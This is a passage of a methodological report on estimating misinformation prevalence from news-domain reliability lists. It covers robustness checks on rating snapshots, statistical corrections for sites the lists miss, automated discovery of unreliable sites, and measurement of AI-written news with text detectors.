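To see whether these changes mattered, the team reran an earlier study by some of its own members. Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022), in *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, had collected about 3.4 million tweets that members of the US Congress and the German and British parliaments posted between January 2016 and March 2022. They left out retweets and matched all the links to a single NewsGuard snapshot from March 2022, which rated 46.5% of the American links after they removed social media and search engines. They reported both the share of links to sites scoring below 60 and the average score of the linked sites:

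| Links posted by | Share below 60, 2016–2018 | Share below 60, 2020–2022 | Average score, 2016–2018 | Average score, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 2.4% | 5.5% | 89.9 | 85.2 |
| Democrats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 94.2 | 94.8 |
| AfD (German far-right party) | 8.3% | 6.4% | 83.9 | 83.0 |

By both measures, Republicans were linking to worse sources than before. But a snapshot from March 2022 may lack sites that had closed by then, which would make the early Republican figure too low and the rise too steep.

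Lasser and colleagues repeated the analysis with the list they had compiled independently of NewsGuard. The Republican share rose from 5.9% to 11.3%, while the Democratic share fell from 0.8% to 0.3%. According to the preprint, *Social media sharing by political elites*, part of that list comes from BuzzFeed, PolitiFact and Zimdars. Sites missing from those old lists would make the shares for later years too low, whereas a 2022 snapshot is likely to have the opposite error. Despite their different weaknesses, both lists show the Republican share roughly doubling, although its level differs by a factor of two between them.

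The 2025 rerun used six older and newer NewsGuard snapshots, and then dynamic matching month by month. The average scores gave much the same results each time, but the share of links to unreliable domains (those scoring below 60) varied. For Republicans, that share was 2% to 3% with some snapshots and 8% with another. *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (2025), the team's conference slides, describes a spike in "untrustworthy" Republican links after 2020 as an example of a trend that binary labels can distort.

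The original conclusion about Republicans still holds, because the average score fell with every snapshot the team used and the independent list gave a consistent result. The size of the increase is much less certain. Anyone quoting the rise from 2.4% to 5.5% should add that it depends on the March 2022 ratings.

### One newspaper doubles a party's share

The AfD's share of links to unreliable domains roughly doubled when the team switched to the 2024 snapshot. Almost all of the increase came from bild.de, the website of Germany's biggest tabloid. Its score had fallen below the cut-off of 60, so every link to it changed from reliable to unreliable. Breitbart, a right-wing American site that also gets many links, is near the cut-off too and presumably caused some of the swing in the Republican figures.

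If the share in the original AfD figures doubled from 6.4%, bild.de must have received about 6 of every 100 rated links that AfD politicians posted. A 10-point cut in its score would then lower the party's average by about 0.6 points, which is less than the normal variation in that average.

Parties that rarely link to unreliable domains are even more sensitive to such a change. The share for the CDU/CSU, Germany's mainstream conservatives, was 0.18%. If 2 of every 100 rated links from its politicians went to bild.de, reclassifying it as unreliable would raise the share about twelvefold.

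Whether older tweets should get the old or new label depends on why the score changed. NewsGuard's *Updates to Ratings* lists several possible reasons, including a change in the site's practices and an error in NewsGuard's own report. If a newspaper lowered its standards in 2023, links from 2018 should keep the old label, as they do under dynamic matching. If analysts had always overrated the newspaper, the new label should apply to every year, and dynamic matching creates a false jump on the day they corrected the mistake.

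Scores also change because sites try to improve them. NewsGuard reports that nearly a quarter of the sites it has rated changed some of their practices to score higher. Disclosing an owner can be enough to raise a site's score above the cutoff, even if its stories are as false as before.

One remedy is to leave a gap between the unreliable and mainstream groups, as Nogara and colleagues did for scores between 30 and 60. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) uses the same gap. A newspaper that slips from 62 to 57 then leaves the mainstream group but doesn't join the unreliable one. Small score changes could still move sites near 30 into or out of the unreliable group.

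An average quality score can also hide a change in the share of links to unreliable sites. Suppose unreliable sites score 30 on average and all others score 92. If that share doubles from 2% to 4%, the average falls only from 90.8 to 89.5, which is easy to miss on a graph. The average can also fall while the share stays stable. *Exposure to untrustworthy news media then and now* found that Germans' exposure to untrustworthy sites was stable between 2017 and 2024, although the quality of the news they visited declined.

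An average, like a share of rated links, ignores unlisted domains. The results hardly changed as NewsGuard added thousands of sites, which suggests that politicians seldom linked to those sites. This is reassuring for studies of politicians, who mostly link to well-known outlets, but it may not hold for ordinary users or for AI content sites. Many studies still use one snapshot of the ratings for a long period. Angermaier and colleagues, for example, applied ratings from September 2024 to tweets going back to 2015.

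### A checklist

These five reruns need no new raters. They are most useful when a researcher decides to run all five before seeing the trend, since it is otherwise tempting to stop at the first one that agrees with the main result.

1. Rerun the analysis with at least three snapshots, from the start, middle and end of the period. Suppose the first snapshot shows prevalence falling from 3.0% to 2.0%, and the last shows it rising from 2.6% to 3.0%. If each snapshot covers its own year best, the first understates growth and the last overstates it. The true change is then somewhere between a fall of a third and a rise of 15%, so the study can't settle the direction. If both snapshots show a fall, it is probably real. This reasoning can fail with a list that rarely deletes sites, because raters have had years to find the older ones and only months to find the newest. Dropping the last year from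 the analysis shows how much that matters.

2. Match dynamically, and look up what changed in the database at every large jump. If a jump coincides with a new score or a batch of added sites, run two more versions. In one, keep every site's first score but let new sites enter. In the other, keep the original set of sites but let their scores change. If the jump appears only in the first version, it comes from added sites, and the earlier figures are probably too low. If it appears only in the second, it comes from re-rated sites, and the researcher needs to find out why their scores changed. A jump that appears in both versions is more likely to reflect a change in what people share.

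3. Leave out the largest sites, first one at a time and then all together. If the result depends on a single site, as it did with bild.de, it is a result about that site, and the paper should name it. If the trend holds among the largest sites but not the small ones, check the small ones by hand, because lists go out of date fastest there. A trend that holds in both groups doesn't depend on a few outliers.

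4. Split the listed sites by launch date. Registration dates are unreliable for this, so use the month when a site first appears in the data or in a traffic ranking, and remember that an old site that grew late will look new. First count the sites that launched in each year. If the list has 60 from 2021, 45 from 2022 and 3 from 2024, raters have probably not caught up, and the last years of the trend are unsafe. Then compare the groups. If links to older sites are falling and links to newer ones are rising, unlisted new sites may well be growing too, so an overall fall is doubtful. If both groups are falling, the ageing of the older sites is not the explanation, but readers may still have moved to sites that nobody has listed.

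5. Compare with a second platform, and include a group of reliable sites on both. If links to unreliable domains fall by the same proportion on each platform, a real decline and an ageing list look exactly alike. If they fall on only one while reliable sites hold steady on both, something probably changed on that platform, unless operators switched to new addresses there alone. A researcher with data from one platform can compare two groups of users instead, as Lasser and colleagues did with the two American parties. An ageing list should lower both groups' figures by about the same proportion, but only if new sites make up a similar share of the unreliable links in each. If one group moves to new sites sooner than the other, its figure will fall faster even though its habits are no better.

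## Find the sites the list lacks and correct the estimate

All five reruns use lists, so none can reveal an unreliable site that no list compiler has found. Links to such a site may still be in the researcher's data, among the links her program couldn't match to a list. She can find the biggest missing sites by reading the most-shared unlisted domains, and estimate the rest from a random sample.

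In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000,000 links, 30,000 go to unreliable domains on the list, 250,000 to outlets rated reliable, and 220,000 to unlisted domains that look like news sites. The other 500,000 go to platforms, shops and other sites that don't publish news. Measured prevalence is 3.0% of all links.

### Read the most-shared unlisted domains

The quickest audit is to rank the unlisted domains by number of links and open the top 50 or 100. This takes a day or two and finds the omissions that affect the estimate most. If one of those domains is an unreliable site with 6,600 links, adding it raises estimated prevalence from 3.0% to 3.7%.

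The top of the ranking may also include genuine news outlets that the list doesn't cover. Angermaier and colleagues found Kenyan, Nigerian and Indian outlets among their most-shared unrated domains. They had selected accounts by language, and people tweet in English in all three countries, but NewsGuard concentrates on North America and Western Europe. The researchers mention these outlets in one sentence and give no counts, so the size of this gap is unknown.

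Such gaps matter if the researcher reports unreliable links as a share of rated links. If 60,000 of the 220,000 unlisted links go to reliable outlets, rating them lowers the unreliable share from 10.7% (30,000 of 280,000) to 8.8% (30,000 of 340,000). She could also limit the study to countries the list covers.

Two variations on the ranking help to find new sites. One is to rank the first and last months separately, since a domain that is absent from the first and near the top of the last has probably launched or taken off in between. The other is to rank domains by the share of people linking to them who also link to listed unreliable sites. An obscure domain where that share is 70% is worth checking before a busier one where it is 4%. This second ranking is not useful for estimating how many new sites there are, because it deliberately puts suspicious ones first.

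She also needs a rule for judging each site, as close as possible to the list's own criteria. Pereira, Greene and colleagues (2023) used a quick rule in *Navigating the Web of Misinformation*. Their annotators picked five articles from each section of a site and labeled the site misinformation if at least three of the five made false claims, promoted conspiracy theories or distorted the facts.

### Estimate the missed links from a random sample

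An audit of the top 100 domains can't show how many links went to the thousands below them. For that, the researcher draws 400 links at random from the 220,000 and rates the site behind each one. Suppose 18 of the 400 lead to unreliable sites:

missed links = 220,000 × 18/400 = 9,900

coverage = 30,000 / (30,000 + 9,900) = 75%

The corrected prevalence is 39,900 of 1,000,000 links, or 4.0%.

Eighteen hits in 400 give a rate of 4.5%, with a standard error of √(0.045 × 0.955 / 400), or about 1.04 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 2.5% to 6.5%. Over that range, the list missed between 5,400 and 14,400 links, its coverage is between 68% and 85%, and prevalence is between 3.5% and 4.4%.

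Even if the sample contains no unreliable links, the list may have missed some. A common rule of thumb is that the upper limit on their share is 3 divided by the sample size. For 400 links that is 0.75%, or 1,650 of the 220,000.

The filter for domains that "look like news" should be loose, because keeping an online shop among the 220,000 only wastes a little reading time, while discarding a conspiracy site leaves it out of the count. If 1% of the 500,000 discarded links led to unreliable sites, she would miss another 5,000, half as many as the sample found. She could check for this with a small second sample from the discarded links.

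Sites that have closed are harder to rate. Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, started with 758 disinformation sites from earlier lists and found that 575 (76%) were inactive. Using web archives and registration databases, they could reconstruct the technical details of only 368 of those 575. Suppose the researcher can't find any copy of the sites behind 20 links in the invented sample. The number of unreliable links is then between 18 and 38, and the estimate of missed links is between 9,900 and 20,900, before accounting for sampling error. Rating the links within weeks of collecting them avoids most of this problem.

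### Draw a new sample for each period

A researcher might be tempted to estimate coverage once and divide every year's figure by 0.75. This corrects the level but not the trend, because each year gets the same multiplier. Separate samples can give a different answer:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Links to listed unreliable domains | 32,000 | 30,000 |
| Links to unlisted news-like domains | 200,000 | 220,000 |
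| Unreliable links in a sample of 400 | 8 | 18 |
| Estimated missed links | 4,000 | 9,900 |
| Coverage | 89% | 75% |
| Measured prevalence | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Corrected prevalence | 3.6% | 4.0% |

Estimated prevalence falls by 6% with the list alone or with a constant correction, but rises by 0.39 points with a sample for each year. Both samples are small, and the margin of error on the difference is about 0.52 points, so the true change could be anything from a slight fall to a rise of 0.9 points. She should conclude that the data don't show a fall.

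Quadrupling the samples to 1,600 links per year would halve the margin to 0.26 points, enough to establish a rise of this size. This would take less than four times the work, because many of the extra links lead to sites she has already rated. She should mix the two years' links together before anyone rates them, so that a gradual change in the raters' standards doesn't look like a difference between the years.

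### What clustering does to the interval

A few domains receive many links each, and every link to a domain gets the same label. Whether this widens the interval depends on how she draws the sample. If she draws individual links at random, the interval above is right for this dataset, even if most of the 18 unreliable links lead to the same site.

It is wrong if she draws domains to save time. Suppose she picks 40 domains, with busier ones more likely to be chosen, takes ten links from each, and finds that two of the domains are unreliable. She has 20 unreliable links out of 400, or 5%, which looks as precise as before. But the other nine links to each domain tell her nothing new, so she really has 40 observations. Statisticians express this as a design effect:

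design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of links per domain and ρ is the similarity of labels within a domain. With ten links per domain and identical labels, it is 1 + 9 × 1 = 10, so 400 links give as much information as 40 independent ones. If two of 40 sampled domains are unreliable, the 95% interval for the unreliable share is 0.6% to 17%, or about 1,300 to 37,000 missed links.

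Clustering also matters if she wants to generalize to other months or users. If 12 of the 18 unreliable links lead to one site that went viral for a week, the estimate may be accurate for her data but not for the next month. She could warn readers about this by reporting how many different domains the 18 links lead to.

Reading the top of the ranking first makes the estimate more precise. A site with 12 hits in a sample of 400 probably has about 6,600 links, and the audit would have found it and counted its links exactly. She then samples only the remaining 213,400 links. If 6 of 400 sampled links are unreliable, that adds 3,200 and brings the total to 9,800. The interval is now about 7,300 to 12,300, a little over half as wide as before.

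### Estimate the number of missing sites from two lists

A researcher who has lists but no links to sample can use capture–recapture, a method from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them and catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish.

Two domain lists can take the place of the two catches. Suppose list A has 200 unreliable domains, list B has 150, and 60 are on both. List A holds 60/150, or 40%, of list B's domains, so it presumably holds about 40% of all unreliable domains:

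total = A × B / both = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500

The two lists have 290 different domains between them, so about 210 are on neither.

This works only if being on one list makes a site neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Copying between lists violates this assumption. If B's compiler copies another 60 domains from A, B grows to 210 and the overlap to 120. The estimated total then falls to 200 × 210 / 120 = 350, and the estimated number of missing sites falls from 210 to 60, although nobody has found a new site.

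Many real lists share sources in this way. In *Mutual Hyperlinking Among Misinformation Peddlers*, Sehgal, Peshin and colleagues (2021) merged four lists with a combined 1,707 entries, covering 1,389 different domains. Two of the four lists draw on PolitiFact. Some entries were also wrong. Where a source gave only a headline, the researchers searched for the site that had published it, and sometimes found imdb.com or people.com instead. Wrong entries push the estimate up because the other list is unlikely to have them. Adding 50 wrong entries to list B in the first example raises the estimated total from 500 to 667.

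The formula also underestimates the total when some sites are more famous than others. Suppose there are 100 famous unreliable sites and 400 obscure ones, and two compilers working independently each find 80 of the famous sites and 40 of the obscure ones. Their lists will share about 64 famous sites and 4 obscure ones. The formula gives 120 × 120 / 68 = 212, less than half the true 500. Estimating the groups separately gives the correct totals, 80 × 80 / 64 = 100 and 40 × 40 / 4 = 400. But the second estimate depends on an overlap of only four sites. If the lists had happened to share two, it would have been 800.

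Lists from different years cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. CRED-1 draws on two lists, OpenSources and Iffy's index, and Loth and colleagues describe the 193 domains on both as independently corroborated. Capture–recapture would give 825 × 2,040 / 193, or about 8,700 unreliable domains, more than three times as many as CRED-1 contains.

That figure is almost certainly too high, because OpenSources stopped in 2017. If half of its sites had closed before Iffy's compilers could review them, only 412 could have been on both lists, and the estimate falls to 4,400. If a fifth of Iffy's sites also launched after 2017, OpenSources could not have listed them, and the estimate falls to 3,500. The 3,500 includes only sites that were running in both periods.

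Capture–recapture also counts sites, not links, and the missing sites may have hardly any readers. It is most useful when two teams have built their lists separately in the same year with the same definition. Otherwise the random sample is better, because it measures the missed links directly.

### Search for new sites automatically

Researchers have also built programs that search for unreliable sites. Each program learns from sites that raters have already judged, then looks for similar ones. Carragher, Williams and Carley used links between sites in *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*. Pereira and colleagues used records of people's browsing, and Hounsel and colleagues used the technical details of how a site is registered and hosted. All three teams tested their programs on rated sites, then checked by hand a sample of what the programs found:

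| Signal | Result on rated sites | Newly flagged sites that proved unreliable | Sites the search can't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between sites | About 84% correct | 47% of 200 | Those with fewer than 10,000 incoming links |
| Browser traffic | 98% correct | 78% of more than 300 | Those with fewer than 3,000 visits a month |
| Registration and hosting | 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | 5% of 100 | Those set up like ordinary news sites |

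The programs did worse on new sites mainly because unreliable sites are rare. Suppose 1 site in 1,000 is unreliable, and a program catches 95% of unreliable sites while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. Among 100,000 sites, it flags 95 unreliable ones and 1,998 others, so fewer than 5% of the sites it flags are unreliable. In a test set where a third or half of the sites are unreliable, that figure would be more than 95%.

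### Links between sites

Carragher and colleagues assume that a site which links heavily to known unreliable sites also links to unknown ones. They started with 1,179 unreliable domains and took the ten domains that linked to each most often, using data from Ahrefs, a company that sells web marketing tools. They kept the 270 that linked to at least three of the known sites and had at least 400,000 links to them in total. They then collected the 100 domains that each of these 270 linked to most, which gave 11,600 candidates. Three classifiers selected the candidates that looked like unreliable, politically extreme news sites, which left about 2,000.

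Two researchers independently rated 200 of these. They judged that 47% often published misinformation, which would mean about 940 unreliable sites among the 2,000. Another 42% weren't news sites, although the program had labeled them all as news. Of the actual news sites, 83% were unreliable. The weak step was therefore recognizing news sites, which people can do quickly.

The 47% does not include the one in seven sampled domains that had died, moved or changed purpose. If all of them had once published misinformation, the share would rise to about 61%, which matters to a researcher studying old links. Archived pages can show what a particular domain used to publish. Links from other sites tend to remain after a site's content changes, so a web shop with incoming links typical of a conspiracy site is worth looking up in an archive.

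The minimum of 10,000 incoming links removes most dead sites, but it also removed more than 500 live ones from the researchers' own data. A month-old AI content site would rarely reach that minimum. The outgoing-link version of the method from Burdisso and colleagues doesn't have this problem, but it works only if new sites link to known ones.

Links are more useful for tracing sites with the same owner. Sehgal and colleagues found that 17.9% of the links on the front pages of unreliable sites went to other unreliable sites, compared with 0.6% on reliable sites. The difference is probably exaggerated, because their reliable sites were the most popular on the web, such as ESPN and Adobe, and not small news outlets. But eight health and science sites that nearly all linked to one another belonged to one company, Webseed, and following their links led to a network of 102 sites with the same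 owner. Since a few hundred operators run most of the French AI content sites that Manach identified, following links may be a good way to find such sites, provided the operators link them together.

Models that learn from links can go out of date, as lists do. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) mapped links between more than 40 million domains in each of three months in late 2024. Only 19% of the links appeared in all three months. A model that used only links classified 73% of domains correctly in October, its training month, but 47.5% in November, worse than random guessing. A model that also used the text of the pages stayed at 81%. Most of the labels came from lists of phishing sites, and fewer than 5,000 came from lists of misinformation, so the exact figures may not hold for news.

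### Browser traffic

Pereira and colleagues used browsing data from Microsoft Edge users who had agreed to share it. For each domain, they calculated where visitors came from and where they went next. The most useful signals were the shares of traffic to and from known unreliable sites. In tests on rated domains, the program's accuracy didn't decline over three consecutive months.

The program would have flagged about 800,000 of all 350 million domains, far too many to check by hand. The researchers therefore ran it only on domains that exchanged visitors directly with a known unreliable site. In one month, it flagged 915 of 31,698 such domains. Checks confirmed 78% of flagged sites, which implies about 714 new unreliable sites. Adding the domains that exchanged visitors with those 31,698 meant searching 40 times as many. The program then flagged 2,046 domains, but only 47% were unreliable,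 or about 961, roughly 250 more than the narrower search found.

They estimate that the narrower search found 81% of the unreliable sites among the domains it covered. This is much less certain than the 78%, because they read only 200 of the domains that the program had cleared and found "a very small number" that might be unreliable. If one of the 200 was unreliable, the program missed about 154 sites and found 82% of the total. If two were, it found 70%. Reading far more of the cleared domains would make a similar check more precise.

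Small new sites are again easy to miss. The researchers drew 50,000 domains at random and dropped more than a third of them because they had fewer than 3,000 visits a month. The search can also miss a site if its readers arrive from Google's recommendations and leave for their email, without passing through any known unreliable site.

### Registration and hosting

Hounsel and colleagues wanted to find disinformation sites before the sites publish anything. They collected 33 features, including the company that registered the domain, the time until the registration expires and whether the name contains a word like "herald". Disinformation sites more often used cheap registrars such as Namecheap, while established news sites tended to use registrars that serve large businesses.

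In a five-day trial the program classified 1,326,151 websites. The team checked 100 of those it had labeled disinformation, and only about 5 were, including two that had never been publicly reported. The rarity of disinformation sites partly explains the errors, but the team also suspects a flaw in its training data. Only about a third of the disinformation sites in that data were still active, while every news site was, so the program may have learned to recognise dead sites.

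Of the three kinds of features, only these are available on a site's first day. But ordinary bloggers use cheap registrars too, and the operator of an unreliable site can buy an old domain. Pereira and colleagues added registration data to their traffic model and found no improvement.

### Sharing patterns and language models

Who shares a site may help show whether it is reliable, even if few other sites link to it. Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, used 24,658 English-language Telegram chats to connect domains that appeared in the same chats more often than chance would predict. They sorted the domains into unreliable, questionable and reliable. A model using only the text of the articles got 55% right, and adding the network raised this to 63%. A model using only how links spread got 47% right without the network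 and 53% with it, compared with 36% for guessing.

The best model with text caught 101 of the 171 unreliable domains in the test, and the best one without text caught 42. The models miss too many to replace a rater, but they may help raters decide which sites to read first. The chats linked to 172,000 domains, but the researchers could train and test only on the 6,106 that the 2023 ensemble rates. They also had to drop 6% of the training domains because those had no significant connection to any other domain. That share would probably be higher among obscure unlisted sites.

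Language models could read and rate some of the sites. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), three models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rates unreliable. But NewsGuard had already found those sites, and models do much worse with unfamiliar names. When Kondrup and colleagues gave a model only domain names, it declined to rate between 20% and 40% of them. With web search, it declined about 5%.

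A model's accuracy also depends on how many articles it reads. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) describes a system that rates a domain from its articles. The system made no mistakes on domains with eight or more articles, but it misjudged Fox News, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates as low in credibility, after reading only one neutral story. AI content sites publish so much that eight articles should be easy to collect.

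Even an accurate model can badly overcount. Suppose a model catches 90% of unreliable links and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among the 220,000 unlisted links, it flags 8,910 of the 9,900 unreliable ones and 10,505 others, or 8.8% in total, nearly twice the true 4.5%. If the researcher knows both error rates, she can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (8.8% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 4.5%

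The result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate were really 7%, the true share would be 2.2%, half as large. She therefore has to measure the rate by checking a sample of her own unlisted links by hand. She should also measure it separately for left-wing and right-wing sites, because all three models in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* wrongly flagged reliable right-leaning sites more often than other reliable sites. If such sites become more popular, false alarms rise, and so does the apparent amount of misinformation.

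### What a search inherits from its starting list

A program that starts from known sites tends to find similar ones. About 90% of the domains that Carragher and colleagues started with had US addresses, as did 80% of those they discovered. Most of the discovered sites with a political label were on the extreme right, like most of the unreliable sites on the starting list. A program that starts from partisan American sites may never reach a network of Nigerian health hoaxes, and measuring what share of the sites it finds are unreliable would not reveal that gap.

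The random sample is a fairer test, because its sites don't come from any list. If a program flags 12 of the 18 unreliable links in the sample, it catches about two-thirds of what the list missed. With so few links, the interval is wide, from 41% to 87%. To see how well the program works as sites change over time, the researcher can also train it only on sites that raters listed before a certain year, then count how many of the sites listed later it finds.

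Adding the sites the program finds to the list can distort the trend in the same way as a recent fixed list, because a search of today's web finds sites that are active today. If the list covered 75% of unreliable links throughout and the new sites raise this to 90% in the last year only, constant misinformation will appear to grow by a fifth. The researcher can reduce the problem by searching each period's links separately, using archived pages for sites that have gone offline, and then drawing a fresh sample from each period to measure what the list still misses.

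## Measure how much AI-written news is published

Generative AI may have increased misinformation by making articles almost free to write. Testing this starts with the supply of AI-written articles and of sites full of them. Reliability ratings can't show this, because they don't record how an outlet writes its articles. Researchers have used three methods, and each can see a different set of sites:

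| Method | What it measures | Sites it can see | Sites it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a text detector over a fixed domain list | The share of articles that AI wrote | Sites that raters had already listed | Sites that launched later |
| Compile a list of AI content sites | The number of such sites | Sites whose use of AI somebody noticed | Sites with careful operators, or in languages nobody searched |
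| Sample new web pages at random | The share of new pages with AI text | Any site in a web archive, whatever its subject | Sites that the archive never saved |

### Run a text detector over a fixed list

A text detector is a program that estimates from the wording whether a machine wrote a text. In *Machine-Made Media*, Hanley and Durumeric (2023) ran one on 15.46 million English-language articles that 3,074 news sites published between 1 January 2022 and 1 May 2023. They checked each site for new articles every day and skipped any shorter than 1,000 characters, because detectors do badly on short texts. They sorted the sites into 1,059 unreliable and 2,015 mainstream ones, using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, Iffy's index and earlier research.

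| Sites | AI-written share, January 2022 | AI-written share, May 2023 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 0.39% | 2.22% | 1.83 |
| Mainstream | 0.88% | 1.39% | 0.51 |

These are averages across sites, so a blog with 20 articles a month counts as much as a news agency with 20,000. If every article counts equally, the AI-written share rose from 1.07% to 1.78%. The 1.07% is higher than the January 2022 average for either group, so sites that published more must have had larger AI-written shares. Some of their AI-written articles were probably routine market reports, because Hanley and Durumeric count text from any automated software, and Bloomberg was already automating nearly a third of its articles in 2019. On mainstream sites, business was the most common subject of AI-written articles. On unreliable sites, the odds of being about health were twice as high for AI-written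 articles as for human-written ones.

### How the threshold affects the result

The detector gives each article a score between 0 and 1, and anything above a threshold counts as AI-written. With a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flagged 5.8% of 10,000 human-written articles from 2015. At that rate, most flagged articles would be human-written wherever AI-written articles are rare. Hanley and Durumeric therefore raised the threshold to 0.98, which cut the false alarm rate to about 1%.

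The higher threshold also misses more AI text. On 1,000 human-written articles that ChatGPT had rewritten, the detector's recall (the share of AI-written articles it catches) was 0.820 with a threshold of 0.5 but only 0.639 with 0.98. On six other test sets, mostly from models older than ChatGPT, recall was 0.972 even with the higher threshold. The 0.639 figure is probably the better guide to recall on AI content sites, since many of them rewrite other outlets' articles.

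The formula for correcting a classifier's errors, from the previous section, also works here. The false alarm rate on unreliable sites can't have been as high as 1%, because the detector flagged only 0.39% of their articles in January 2022. The true share in May 2023 then depends on how many of those early flags were mistakes:

| Assumption | Corrected share on unreliable sites, May 2023 |
|---|---|
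| No false alarms, recall 0.639 | 3.5% |
| False alarm rate 0.39%, recall 0.639 | 2.9% |
| False alarm rate 0.39%, recall 0.972 | 1.9% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 474% rise on unreliable sites, is much more sensitive to false alarms. If false alarms made up 0.30 points of the 0.39% flagged in January 2022 and the same 0.30 points in May 2023, the share of articles correctly flagged as AI-written rose from 0.09% to 1.92%, a 21-fold increase instead of a nearly sixfold one. The rise would still be 1.83 percentage points, so that figure is safer to quote.

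Hanley and Durumeric also counted the sites that published at least one AI-written article in a 30-day period. The count rose from 110 to 179 for unreliable sites and from 697 to 940 for mainstream ones. But with a false alarm rate of 1%, a site that publishes 100 human-written articles a month has a 63% chance of having at least one flagged as AI-written. The count could also rise just because sites publish more, and the monthly total of articles grew by 19% over the study.

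### The jump after ChatGPT's release

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eleven months into the study. Hanley and Durumeric used an interrupted time series to test whether the AI-written share jumped at that point. This method models how the share changed before the release, projects that pattern forward, and measures how far the later data depart from it. On unreliable sites, the share jumped by 0.50 percentage points more than projected. On mainstream sites, it rose by 0.04 points, which was not statistically significant.

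Most of the change came from sites with few visitors. The researchers grouped the sites by their popularity among users of Google's Chrome browser:

| Popularity rank | Sites | Unreliable: rise over the whole study | Unreliable: jump at ChatGPT's release | Mainstream: rise over the whole study | Mainstream: jump at ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10,000 | 125 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
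| 10,000 to 100,000 | 511 | 1.77 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 1,164 | 1.38 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 802 | 1.55 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Below 10 million | 472 | 3.42 | 1.68 | 2.13 | 0.79 |

(All the rises and jumps are in percentage points.)

Hanley and Durumeric say this analysis doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the jump. A few sites can also move the average for a small group. They found that three unreliable sites in particular drove an earlier increase and then sharply cut their AI output the next month.

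To check this without the detector, they searched for phrases that ChatGPT produces when it refuses or can't do a task, such as "as an AI language model". They found 570 articles on 280 sites. The rate rose from almost none at the start of 2022 to nearly six a day by the end of April 2023, which matches the timing in the detector's results. But some of the articles on Forbes, which had the most (32), and the technology site The Register (13) were probably reports about ChatGPT that quoted it.

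As sites published more AI-written articles, Reddit links to those from unreliable sites rose only slightly, from about 0.4 a day in February 2022 to 0.5 a day in March 2023. Comparing articles from the same site, Hanley and Durumeric found that human-written ones received about 5.6 more comments on average than AI-written ones.

### What later studies found

The study's data end five months after ChatGPT's release, so its percentages are early estimates. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between June and September 2025, and found that 9.1% were partly or wholly AI-written. That figure is not directly comparable with the 1.39% for mainstream sites in 2023, because it covers different newspapers, comes from a different detector and includes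 articles that mix human and AI text. The paper also used a single detector to analyze opinion pieces in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, and found that the AI-written share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025.

Their detector, Pangram, raises far fewer false alarms than Hanley and Durumeric's. It flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, or 0.1%. It is less clear how much AI text it misses. Russell and colleagues compared it with GPTZero, another commercial detector, on 1,000 articles. The two agreed on 98.4% of those that Pangram labeled human-written but only 78.4% of those it labeled AI-written. The researchers think much of the disagreement comes from articles that mix human and AI writing.

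In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduced false alarms by counting an article as AI-written only if at least two of three detectors flagged it. They first tested the detectors on about 17,000 Washington Post articles from 2012 to 2017, and the least accurate was right 97% of the time. A majority vote removes most mistakes that only one detector makes, but not those that detectors share. Some of the remaining false alarms were weather forecasts and subscription adverts written from templates.

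Both studies also found more AI text at smaller outlets. Ansari and colleagues found that the share of opinion articles written by AI rose about tenfold at local news outlets after ChatGPT's release, but much less at major ones. In the 2025 newspaper data, 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 used AI, compared with 1.7% at larger ones.

AI use also affects accuracy at newspapers that a domain list may well rate as reliable. Russell and colleagues checked 100 AI-written and 100 human-written articles by hand, and found invented or incorrect claims in 41 of the AI-written articles and 5 of the human-written ones. Typical errors were fabricated quotes, wrong statistics and wrong dates.

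AI text has also become more common in known disinformation. According to *Beyond speculation* (2025), the share of machine-written texts in MultiClaim, a dataset that pairs social media posts with fact-checks, rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023. The 2021 figure predates ChatGPT, so it may consist largely of human-written texts misclassified as machine-written.

### Sites that launched to publish AI text

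Outdated lists are a particular problem here because the sites that publish the most AI text may be new. Hanley and Durumeric acknowledge that their study largely misses unreliable sites that appeared after ChatGPT's release. It measures how quickly sites already known to raters adopted AI.

A rough calculation suggests how much that could leave out. The 1,059 unreliable sites published 3.39 million articles in 16 months, or about 212,000 a month. If 2.22% of them were AI-written, these sites published roughly 4,700 AI-written articles a month. *Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023) describes 49 AI content sites that NewsGuard found in April 2023. If each published 30 articles a day, together they produced about 44,000 a month, more than nine times as many. Some published hundreds a day.

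Adding these 49 sites to the list would raise the AI-written share on unreliable sites from about 2% to 19%. This overstates the effect, because the 49 sites publish in seven languages and most were not spreading misinformation. But a few dozen new sites could publish more AI-written articles than a thousand established ones.

### NewsGuard's list of AI content sites

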